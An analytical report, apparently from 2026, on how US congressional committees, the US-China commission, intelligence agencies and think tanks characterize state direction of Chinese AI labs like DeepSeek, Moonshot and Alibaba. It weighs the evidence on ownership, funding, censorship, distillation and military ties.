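# How Western analysts characterize state direction of Chinese frontier AI labs

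## Chinese AI labs, the party-state and what "state-directed" can mean

China has about half a dozen frontier labs, companies whose general-purpose AI models come close to the best in the world: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance. None of the six is a state-owned enterprise, but all operate under a party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the central and local government bodies it controls. Western analysts disagree about how far the party-state directs the labs. Arguments in Washington over chip exports, sanctions and a US-China race to advanced AI depend on the answer.

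The disagreement is clearest in the case of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model of the time and cost far less to use. That April, the US House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), whose subtitle calls the company the Communist Party's "latest tool" for spying, stealing and subverting US export controls.

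Many China specialists saw DeepSeek's success differently. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by their own developers' success. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business outlet, noted that the model's funding, which came from a little-known hedge fund, had startled observers as much as the model itself. In Australia, Sun and Zhang (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek’s success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies* that the company's founder had never studied abroad and had hired from Chinese universities.

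The two camps were addressing partly different questions, and both accounts could be true of the same company. The committee's evidence concerned where DeepSeek sends user data, how its model censors answers, and whose chips and model outputs were used to build it. The scholars wrote about who founded and funded the company and whether anyone in Beijing expected its rise.

### The labs

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, already used AI to trade, and he had been accumulating Nvidia chips since 2021. The state also played a part in this history, though an unintended one. A writer for Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, traced High-Flyer's change of direction to Beijing's 2021 crackdown on speculative investment.

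Liang held nearly 90 percent of DeepSeek until June 2026, when he took outside money for the first time, according to people close to the deal cited in *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint. Most of the investors put their money into a partnership that he manages and got no voting rights. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the one exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. It invested about $150 million, some 2 percent of the round.

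State investors were more prominent in a second funding round that autumn. Citing earlier press accounts, 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, that state capital made up 27 percent of the roughly 105.5 billion yuan raised (about $15 billion). 刘 also concluded from the company register that Liang still had control. China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, were among the 31 new partners. According to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, they had no voting rights either.

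The other five labs have varied origins. Alibaba, the e-commerce group that Jack Ma and his partners started in Hangzhou in 1999, makes the Qwen models; its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. ByteDance, which Zhang Yiming founded in 2012, owns Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, and runs the Doubao chatbot. Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, in 2023. Yan Junjie, who previously worked at the facial-recognition company SenseTime, founded the Shanghai start-up MiniMax in 2021. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is the closest of the five to a public institution because researchers at Tsinghua, a state university in Beijing, spun it out in 2019. Zhipu and MiniMax are already publicly traded, and Moonshot and DeepSeek are preparing to list, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge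 to leading US labs*.

Other Chinese organizations besides these six also develop powerful models. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include tech giants such as Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, start-ups such as StepFun, and a non-profit, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They judged government support for open models to be substantial but "not the sole determinant" of the models' success.

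### Ministries, provinces and plans

Several government bodies deal with the labs, and they compete with one another. Under the State Council, China's cabinet, the National Development and Reform Commission does economic planning, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs industrial policy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research programmes. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, including what chatbots may tell the public. Provinces and cities independently give out subsidies and try to attract companies.

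The Carnegie researchers give an example from practice. In April 2023 the internet regulator drafted rules that would have required generative AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs. No developer could have complied. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other firms lobbied in private, and the final rules of July 2023 were much softer, with the planning commission as second signatory. This is hard to reconcile with the view that labs simply take orders, although the regulator continued to write the rules and the companies still needed its approval.

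Western accounts of state direction often start from three national plans. The State Council issued the first, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in 2017, before DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or Zhipu existed. It aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and local governments responded with research parks and subsidies. But the Carnegie Endowment researchers point out that officials at the time understood AI as computer vision, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not yet see the potential of generative models.

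The second plan, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI across the economy. In mid-2025 the Carnegie researchers called it "more like a policy meme" than a policy, because it assigned no duties to particular ministries. Provinces acted on it anyway. Liaoning, for example, announced plans for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. In August 2025 the State Council issued a formal text for the plan, setting a goal of more than 70 percent penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

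The third is the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature approved in March 2026. *China Bulletin* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a US congressional body, counts more than 50 mentions of AI in the plan, far more than in the previous one. The planners endorse open-source models, basic research and several parallel routes to general AI. They also single out multimodal models, AI agents, robotics and swarm intelligence, and the bulletin notes that this wording "tracks closely with recent industry developments" at firms such as Alibaba. That suggests planners were at least partly writing down what companies had already begun to build.

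Five-year plans mostly bind officials. They set goals for ministries and lower levels of government, which then write their own plans with some room to adapt. Since 2006, planners have divided numerical targets into "binding" and "anticipated" ones. Binding targets are obligations on governments, and in the 14th plan they mostly concerned energy, the environment and food. The target for growth in research spending was "anticipated". A private lab breaks no law by ignoring the plan, but the plan affects it indirectly when an official who wants promotion offers it money, computing power or a contract.

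Many US documents rely on the concept of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of moving technology and resources between civilian firms and the armed forces. Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy in 2015. The commission staff read the 15th plan as aiming to speed up the transfer of civilian technology to military use and to align civilian and military standards. This is good evidence of what the party-state wants from companies, but to establish whether a given lab has supplied the armed forces, analysts have to examine that lab's contracts, its personnel and how its technology is used.

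### Five kinds of state involvement

"State-directed" can mean at least five different things. The categories below are this report's own, and analysts often switch between them without saying so.

| Kind | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A state body holds shares or votes in the lab | Company registers, voting agreements |
| Funding | Public money reaches the lab as investment, grants or tax relief | Accounts, fund disclosures |
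| Instruction | The state sets what the lab researches, builds or buys | An order, and a change of course that follows from it |
| Permission | The state can approve or block what the lab has chosen to do | Licensing rules, refusals |
| Compelled cooperation | The state can require the lab to hand over data, technology or help, whether or not it has yet done so | A statute shows the power; only an actual demand shows its use |

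These senses of "state-directed" need to be kept apart because each can occur without the others. In its first two years DeepSeek had one dominant private owner and private money, but it still had to go through the internet regulator's registration process before it could offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The regulator registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 China's planning commission told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to accept no American capital without clearance. Needing that permission was a serious constraint on Moonshot, which was in the middle of raising a billion dollars, but its management still chose what to build.

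State investment can also come without voting rights, as with China Mobile's stake in DeepSeek. Early reports of such investment can be wrong. The same Fortune article reported that a state chip fund was leading DeepSeek's first funding round, but a month later the Wall Street Journal's sources put the state's contribution at $150 million.

Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025), a broadcast investigation from the week of the DeepSeek panic, conflates different kinds of state involvement. It relies in part on Zhejiang provincial authorities' listing of High-Flyer as a "National High-tech Enterprise", a status that brings tax breaks and research subsidies. The reporters inferred from this that the Chinese government supported the company "at the highest level", but hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies hold the same status. The listing shows that High-Flyer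 had access to modest public funding through a provincial office, but it is not evidence that the state gave the company instructions.

One fair objection to this sorting is that permission can shade into instruction. A regulator with the power to refuse a licence, an investor or a passport seldom has to give an order, because managers will guess what it wants and do it. Carnegie Endowment researchers thought that after R1, labs that had enjoyed wide latitude over their own safety policies might hesitate to depart from the party's unspoken norms. If the objection is right, labs will comply before anyone tells them to, and that can be checked against what they did when their interests and Beijing's wishes diverged. In the best-known case, Chinese authorities reportedly pushed DeepSeek to train on domestic chips after R1, and the company ran into technical trouble when it tried.

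### Article 7 and the power to compel

Claims about compelled cooperation nearly always cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of June 2017. It requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help.

On the broad reading, the law is enough to give Beijing access to any foreign users' data that a lab holds. The duty covers every company, the law does not define "intelligence work" narrowly, and Article 10 allows the agencies to operate abroad as well as at home.

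On the narrow reading, Article 7 is a general statement of civic duty of a kind common in Chinese law. The words "in accordance with law" make that duty subject to the limits in other legislation, and Article 8 commits the intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organizations. Critics usually reply that these limits offer little protection because the party controls the courts, so a company that refused would have nobody independent to appeal to.

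That reply is persuasive, but it weakens the statute as evidence. If the party-state can get what it wants regardless of the statute's wording, then it could already do so before 2017, and Article 7 changed little. The article also applies to DeepSeek in the same way as to any other Chinese company, so it is a reason to worry about any of them that holds sensitive data, but it doesn't help analysts distinguish a lab that works closely with the security services from one that has never heard from them. The lack of public cases doesn't show that the agencies leave the labs alone, because the same article requires anyone who receives a request to keep it secret.

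### Who the analysts are

Much of the case for state direction comes from bodies that Congress set up to look for danger. Congress created one of them, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), in October 2000, while it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that lawmakers approved closer trade but wanted someone to monitor China and the executive branch.

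The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Charter* provides for twelve commissioners, three appointed by each party's leadership in each chamber of Congress. They must report every year on the national security implications of economic ties with China and recommend action. The required topics range from weapons proliferation to food safety but do not include the independence of Chinese companies. Leland Miller, another commissioner, described staff who often tell commissioners that the evidence will not support a claim, so the mandate does not make the work careless.

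The House Select Committee is newer and narrower. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023) authorizes it only to investigate and make policy recommendations on the Communist Party's "economic, technological, and security progress" and its competition with the United States. The committee cannot take legislative action on any bill, so it has to persuade other members. By December 2023, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) described its work as investigating the "threats" the party poses, a stronger word than any in its mandate. It also chooses its witnesses. In April 2026 it heard from Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, on China's "illicit campaign" to acquire American AI. The intelligence agencies and the Pentagon must also report to Congress every year, the agencies on threats to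 the United States and the Pentagon on China's military.

Endowments, donations and grants fund think tanks and universities, which mostly choose their own questions. Their funding is a poor guide to their conclusions. The Jamestown Foundation, for example, is a Washington research group that watches China and Russia for a policy audience. Its *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* describes DeepSeek as backed primarily by a hedge fund and treats the idea that the company's Beijing presence brings it state support as online speculation, although such a group might seem likely to favor the state-directed account.

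## How congressional reports argue that the labs serve the state

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls DeepSeek the party's latest tool. In eleven pages of text, the committee charges the company with sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. A page before these charges describes the company's owner and its links to the state. Readers can trace most of the report's claims through its 43 endnotes. The committee relied mainly on news stories, security companies and Chinese regulations, and for a few points on documents that only it holds.

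### The founder and the Hangzhou corridor

The committee found from Chinese company filings that Liang Wenfeng controlled DeepSeek through a partnership that held 99 percent of it. His hedge fund had put in about $420 million. The report mentions no state shareholder and no grant to the company, so the committee's evidence on ownership and early funding agrees with that of the scholars who describe DeepSeek as a private firm.

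The committee still calls DeepSeek's connections to state interests "significant". The company operates in the Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a subsidized development zone that officially takes its guidance from Xi Jinping Thought. Liang studied under Xiang Zhiyu, whose research includes drone swarms and battlefield systems. The committee also reports "ties" between Liang's companies and Zhejiang Lab, which China's science ministry assigns a central national role, but doesn't say what those ties are.

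These links rest on weak sources. For the corridor, the committee cites Hangzhou's plan for its AI industry, which dates from December 2021, more than a year before DeepSeek existed. The plan can show what the city hoped to get from companies in the zone, but not what DeepSeek received or gave in return. For Liang's teacher and Zhejiang Lab, the committee cites the Jamestown Foundation, whose article on the lab is the one that describes DeepSeek as backed primarily by a hedge fund. DeepSeek's address in the zone is much weaker evidence of state funding than a subsidy or contract from the zone would be, since every other company there has an address in it too.

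The claim became stronger with repetition. The report's press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), applied the phrase about Xi Jinping Thought to the company's ownership and leadership, while the report had applied it to the zone. The press release also called the owner "CCP-linked" and misspelled Liang's name. CyberScoop, a trade publication, described the corridor as a state-sponsored development agency and DeepSeek as part of it. Neither the press release nor the article offered new evidence for the stronger wording.

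### Data and censorship

The House Select Committee on China begins its spying charge with DeepSeek's privacy policy, under which the app collects chat histories, device details and typing patterns and sends them to China. The evidence of a link to the state comes from Feroot Security, a cybersecurity company whose researchers found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connects to China Mobile, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee concedes that the extent of data transmission "remains unconfirmed". But in the next paragraph it writes that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks the Chinese government controls, and it ends by calling the app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering.

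Feroot's discovery is a good reason to keep the app off government phones, but it is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's relationship with the party-state, because China's big carriers are all state-owned and a Chinese internet company can hardly avoid them. It would show only that the state has the power to compel DeepSeek's cooperation. As evidence of that power, the committee cites four Chinese statutes, including the National Intelligence Law and, oddly, the Personal Information Protection Law, much of which restricts what companies may do with personal data. The committee cites no case in which an agency asked DeepSeek for anything.

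The committee also emphasizes the app's poor encryption, which the mobile-security company NowSecure had documented, and questions why anyone would design an app that way. Carelessness is a more likely explanation than espionage. Any eavesdropper along the route, including an American one, can read unencrypted traffic, and an intelligence service with access to DeepSeek's servers would not need to intercept it.

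The evidence on censorship is much better. The committee takes its main figure from Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software, which found that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers to 85 percent of politically sensitive questions. Wired had reported that a filter deletes answers as the user watches and that training also leaves a bias in the model itself. The committee also quotes the Chinese rules of July 2023, which require generative AI services to reflect "core socialist values". The press release again overstated the finding by giving the figure as more than 85 percent of DeepSeek's responses, without limiting it to politically sensitive questions.

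Every public chatbot in China must meet the 2023 rules to be permitted. The committee's summary describes the censorship "as required by Chinese law". The rules restrict a finished model's public output, which one could call state instruction about what to build, but they leave the lab to decide what kind of model to develop, how to train it and whether to release its weights. DeepSeek's compliance can't show that it is closer to the party than Alibaba and ByteDance, which work under the same rules.

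The committee tries to support a stronger claim with trial measures on ethics review in science and technology. These require algorithms to be "controllable", which the committee takes to mean that the government gets direct influence over AI decisions and may modify a model's behaviour. In writing on AI ethics, the word normally means that a system's operators can control it. The committee gives no example of an official using the measures to change a model.

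### Copied models and restricted chips

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is common and often legitimate when the owner of the stronger model agrees. The House Select Committee on China judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models without consent. Its main evidence is a letter in which OpenAI reported that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's safeguards and that R1's reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models. Other American executives told the committee that they had "high confidence" in the charge. They may be right, but they are DeepSeek's competitors, and outsiders cannot check the letter because the committee has published only part of it.

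The committee's summary calls the distillation "unlawful" and supports this by quoting a clause in OpenAI's terms of use that forbids customers to build competing models from its outputs. Breaking that clause is a wrong by one company against another. Nothing in the published part of the letter suggests that an official asked for the copying, paid for it or knew about it.

The chip charge depends on an estimate by SemiAnalysis, an analytics firm, that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Half of them were H20s, which Nvidia sold in China and which the committee asks the government to add to the export controls. Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* says that on 15 April 2025, a day before the committee's report came out, the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell H20s. The estimate also includes 10,000 A100s, which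 Nvidia could sell to China before the 2022 controls, and 10,000 H800s, which it made for Chinese customers under those controls. The remaining chips, about 10,000 H100s, are the hardest to explain by lawful purchase.

As evidence of smuggling, the committee says prosecutors in Singapore charged three men over the illegal export of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But according to the Reuters headline in its endnote, the charge was fraud, and it was the media that linked the case to Nvidia chips. The committee also writes that Chinese companies evade the controls "often with state backing", but it gives no source for those words. State backing would be a different and more serious kind of evidence. Without that claim, the chip evidence is about a company trying to obtain the hardware it needed.

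### From the findings to a "tool"

John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, called DeepSeek a weapon in the party's arsenal, "designed to spy on Americans, steal our technology, and subvert U.S. law". Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, released the report with him. The argument behind this language is roughly that DeepSeek is an instrument of the state because it did things that help China and harm the United States, and because Chinese law allows the state to demand its help. But the committee does not show anyone in the party setting DeepSeek a task, as calling it an instrument would ordinarily imply.

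The report's only evidence about official behaviour around R1's release comes from Graphika, a company that studies online networks. Graphika found that social media accounts affiliated with China amplified and celebrated the model after it came out. That would fit a planned operation, but it fits at least as well with a government claiming some of the credit for a private success.

The difference between possible and actual access hardly matters for some decisions, such as whether staff may use the app. An official can assume access because a mistake could be serious and other chatbots are available. The committee's statement that DeepSeek's outputs "must be assumed to serve Beijing's strategic interests" makes sense as a similar rule of caution. But on the next page the committee calls DeepSeek a system designed to serve the party, which is a claim about intentions. The report's only evidence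 for that claim is the censorship, which partly supports it.

### Whose campaign is distillation?

A year later, distillation had become the committee's main charge, and it was directed at several labs. In April 2026 the committee published a report on chips and chipmaking tools, and on 16 April it held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The word "campaign" suggests that someone is coordinating the labs, but Moolenaar's opening remarks were less sweeping. As quoted in Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, he spoke of Chinese companies "buying what they legally can" and "stealing what they cannot". The witnesses gave the committee different grounds for thinking that the companies' actions were coordinated.

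Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, argued that distillation lets Chinese companies build models close to the frontier without costly innovation. He grouped it with old-fashioned economic espionage and other methods the party "might employ in the future". He told the committee that these methods escalate by nature and "in their natural limit" involve substantial support from the party's national security agencies. He argued that the government should therefore act before that point.

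That forecast is plausible. If American labs make casual copying harder, Chinese labs may want help that only an intelligence service can give, and the agencies would have a motive to offer it. But the forecast describes where the process would end up if nothing stopped it. When Mahmood discussed distillation that was already happening, he relied on a memo OpenAI had sent the committee in February 2026, in which OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.

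Chan (2026), a scholar at the Brookings Institution's China centre, also testified. He agreed that the distillation was serious but objected, in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that it does "not fully explain" how good the Chinese models are. He argued that distillation improves a model only up to a point, and that the labs have published technical reports containing innovations that American researchers recognize as genuine. He added that many Chinese researchers attend the leading AI conferences, making up as much as half of those at one conference in 2022. The technical reports are the stronger evidence, because a conference head count covers a whole research community and shows little about what six companies can do.

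The Select Committee itself had conceded part of this in 2025. *DeepSeek Unmasked* called R1 an imitation, but a few pages later its recommendations described DeepSeek's rise as a warning that China "remains capable of rapidly innovating" despite American efforts.

Chan and Mahmood disagree about how much the labs owe to copying, which is separate from how much they owe to the state. A lab could be wholly private or work to a ministry's orders whether it learned from OpenAI's outputs or invented everything itself. Chan's testimony on official aims bears more directly on state direction. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology that will speed up many industries and services. DeepSeek, by contrast, has described AGI as its goal, so if Chan is right about the policymakers, the best-known lab has been pursuing something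 they did not ask for.

The American developers also accuse companies. OpenAI described the conduct of "DeepSeek employees" in its 2025 letter and accused Chinese companies in its 2026 memo. Chan drew on accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and also attributed the distillation to the labs. None of the passages that the committee or its witnesses quoted from these companies describes a state agency ordering the work, paying for it or lending staff. The developers would have had little reason to play down state involvement, since a foreign government alarms Washington more than a start-up does. But a company monitoring its own systems sees accounts and requests, and could easily miss an official behind them.

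Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission note in a bulletin dated two weeks before the hearing that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu also face accusations of large-scale distillation, and that the practice has continued despite a Chinese desire to depend less on Western technology. China's leaders, they write, "have yet to apply the same pressure" on training methods as on the use of domestic chips. So the leadership has intervened over hardware, while the labs have chosen their training methods with less interference. Distillation is even in some tension with official policy, because a lab that learns from American models still depends on them.

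Even if Beijing tolerates its companies' copying of American models, that does not make the copying a state programme. Governments have often ignored their own firms' infringement of foreign intellectual property without planning any of it. A defender of the committee's position could answer that toleration is a kind of support, since the party-state polices speech, capital and data closely and could presumably stop the copying if it objected. That is fair, and it would justify complaining to Beijing or penalizing the companies.

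### The commission and its staff

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission writes less often about the labs than about the Chinese economy as a whole. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) opens by describing Chinese leaders who "funnel state resources into high-tech manufacturing" and flood foreign markets with subsidized goods. The chapter on innovation, *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), attributes China's progress to "comprehensive strategic planning, massive state funding, and adaptive implementation". The commissioners argue that this combination allowed China to overcome earlier failures of industrial policy.

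The chapter's central idea is the "industrial commons", a base of capabilities that the state builds up and the whole country benefits from. The commissioners compare it to roads and bridges. This theory is more careful than the one in *DeepSeek Unmasked* and more compatible with private initiative, since a government can build roads without deciding where people travel. On this view, DeepSeek could owe a good deal to public investment in universities, electricity and networks and still have decided for itself to build R1. The phrase "comprehensive strategic planning", which the chapter applies to manufacturing, is harder to apply to language models, because the planners of 2017 had not foreseen the technology that mattered.

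*Two Loops*, a working paper that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission released in March 2026, explains Chinese strength in AI mainly by how models spread and what companies do with them. Open-weight models are cheap to adopt and reduce the computing power a company needs to use AI. Factories that use them generate industrial data that outsiders don't have, and the data help improve the next round of applications. The more this cycle runs on ordinary hardware, the less it depends on the most advanced chips. The paper concludes that even successful U.S. controls on the computing power used for training may not prevent China from gaining an advantage based on its physical economy.

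This kind of process could run without anyone directing it. A lab releases its weights because it wants users, and a manufacturer downloads them because they cost little. The Chinese state speeds up the process with subsidies and adoption targets. Yet the paper's subtitle, which refers to "China's Open AI Strategy", implies that the country has a single strategy set by a single actor.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November 2026. It has 705 pages and thirty recommendations, ten marked as key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Two of its chapter titles present China as a single actor with a plan. The chapter on the AI technology stack (everything from chips to finished models) is called "Silicon to Sovereignty", and its subtitle refers to a Chinese bid for control "from Wafer to Weights". The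 chapter before it, on data, is called "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize".

Beijing has pressed labs to use domestic chips, as the commission's staff reported in April, so there is a good case for describing state direction over chips. The same staff found no comparable pressure over how labs train their models. A phrase like "from wafer to weights" covers both chips and models, and a reader could easily assume that the state runs the model labs the way it pushes the chip industry.

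Press accounts of the 2026 report focus on hardware and hostile intent. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relayed a CNBC story, the commission found that the Chinese army is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that a large gap in computing power remains, mainly because of US export restrictions. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, quoted the commissioners as listing "AI-enhanced influence campaigns aimed at the U.S. public" among Beijing's destabilizing activities. Evidence that the state uses AI in such campaigns doesn't settle who decided what DeepSeek or Moonshot would build.

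The staff and the commissioners differ in tone. In the April bulletin, the staff write that DeepSeek "purportedly" had trouble with Huawei's chips, that other labs stand accused of distillation, and that the leadership has "yet" to press them about it. They name companies and separate what those companies did from what officials wanted. In their annual reports, the commissioners write about Beijing and China, and about bids and arsenals. One likely reason is that the annual report is a consensus text in which appointees of both parties warn Congress and ask it to act, and they can agree more easily on alarm about China than on the internal affairs of a company in Hangzhou. The commission's best-known proposal on AI, its 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, also came from the commissioners.

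### The joint report of November 2026

Two days after the commission's report, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The Select Committee may not produce many more such reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (2026) points out that a new House majority will decide in January whether to renew the committee.

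*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) was mostly about an app that sends data to China. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) had to make a different case, because an American company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, where the data can stay. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its main model on one from Moonshot. The committees' chairmen therefore base their argument on American companies' dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which spread because they were cheap and good, and proved expensive to remove.

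The chairmen also make the stronger claim that the developers of these models increasingly "answer to Beijing". They cite the State Council's call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who describe cheap exports as a way to bind foreign users to Chinese technology. They add that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help the leading labs sustain heavy losses.

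The evidence about funding is stronger than any the Select Committee had in 2025, when DeepSeek's known backing was private. State investors have since put money into the company, some of it without voting rights. The policy documents are weaker evidence. Chinese labs were already releasing open-weight models when the 15th Five-Year Plan endorsed the practice, so the endorsement cannot have started it. The researchers at the academy were describing what cheap exports can achieve, not giving orders to a lab.

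Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The chairmen present this as the next stage of a plan in which China first attracts users and then raises the price. But the labs could just as well have given their models away for commercial reasons, and officials could have begun to worry later about what was leaving the country. The state would be using its power to allow or block releases in either case, but only in the chairmen's account did it direct the original releases.

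In discussing distillation, the chairmen shift from describing the actions of developers to describing those of the state. They write that federal investigators found that "major PRC developers" had harvested the outputs of American models, and in the next sentence they write that Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), makes the same shift in its headline, where "China" is trying to get American companies addicted.

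The comparison with Huawei is also less exact than it looks. The chairmen are right that a downloaded model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because users can modify it, rename it and build it into other products. But a company that has the weights can keep using them even if the lab changes the licence for its next version or Beijing forbids further exports. The company would depend on the lab if it needed each new release, but a buyer who can switch to another developer's model is less exposed than a rural carrier with Huawei equipment on every tower. The remaining risk is that training can leave behaviour in the model that ordinary tests miss, which is a reason to examine Chinese models closely, whoever gave the lab its instructions.

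## What intelligence and defence bodies say about military ties

Members of Congress build their case against the labs mostly from public material. The intelligence agencies and the Pentagon also have intercepts and informants, so their judgement should count for more, but they have published little about any particular lab. Their annual reports describe what China wants from AI and how its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), hope to use it. The direct accusations against DeepSeek and Alibaba came from an unnamed official and a memo obtained by a newspaper.

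### The annual reports

The Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report that U.S. intelligence agencies give Congress each year, looks mainly at the twelve months ahead. The March 2026 edition calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and says that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). It lists China's advantages as a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and growing partnerships abroad. The AI section names no Chinese company.

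In the 2025 edition, the agencies made much the same claim with a qualifier, judging that China almost certainly had a national strategy to overtake the United States by 2030. US analytic standards reserve "almost certainly" for a probability of 95 percent or more, while "probably" can mean as little as 55 percent. The agencies could safely drop the qualifier in 2026 because the State Council had announced the 2030 goal in its 2017 plan. They do not claim in this passage that the labs take instructions from the state.

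US intelligence agencies also wrote in 2025 that the PLA probably planned to use language models to produce fake news and false personas. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the 2026 edition of the agencies' threat report omits disinformation. Even the 2025 passage was about how the PLA wanted to use such models, regardless of who built them.

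The Pentagon comes closer to making a claim about companies. Its latest China report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), appeared in late December 2025 and mostly covers 2024. In passages quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), officials credit China's progress on language models to its "commercial and academic AI sectors". They write that the PLA uses military-civil fusion to "ensure" that these sectors give "robust, continuous support" to military research.

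The officials do not qualify that sentence with "probably", and they name no company, contract or order in it. In the next sentence they make a weaker claim, that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to build private breakthroughs into its systems. An army can have that opportunity without any lab's help if the breakthroughs are free to download. The previous year's edition was similarly imprecise. Officials described the army's interest in deepfakes and its shortage of staff with good foreign-language skills, and then listed Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei as developers of generative AI. They did not write that these companies were making deepfakes for the army, though a reader could easily make that connection.

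The U.S. Department of Defense is fairly restrained in its assessment of China's AI weapons. It describes the AI features that Chinese manufacturers advertised at the 2024 Zhuhai air show as either aspirational or modest, and says many of the unmanned systems still need people to set fixed targets or fly them remotely. It expects commercial AI to help China's army more in cyberspace, where the technology "probably will" improve some attacks and defences.

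The Pentagon discusses DeepSeek in its account of how China copes with a shortage of advanced chips. Officials cite the company's research on getting more from older hardware, and they report that DeepSeek and High-Flyer stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which matches the estimate the House Select Committee used. The Pentagon presents the stockpile as a way for industry to soften the effect of new export controls, but attributes the transfer of talent and designs from foreign chip companies to "government institutions". Congressional reports often omit this useful distinction between industry and government activity. The officials also said that smuggling networks have likely allowed companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei to get American chips for projects "with potential military significance", according to a summary by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

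Both annual reports deliberately omit some information. The agencies offer policymakers more "in a classified setting", and The Edge Singapore notes that Congress receives a classified version of the Pentagon's findings. The public reports may therefore leave labs unnamed to protect a source, but outsiders can't treat that possibility as evidence of military ties.

### The accusations against DeepSeek and Alibaba

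In June 2025 a senior State Department official, whom Reuters did not name, went much further than the annual reports. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls* quotes the official as saying that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official added that this effort went "above and beyond open-source access" to the company's models.

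The second remark matters most, because in it the official was anticipating the defence that DeepSeek publishes its models and can't control who uses them. That defence would fail if the company had sent engineers to a military unit, adapted a model for one or handed over an unreleased version. But the excerpts of the interview that other outlets carried contain no example of such help.

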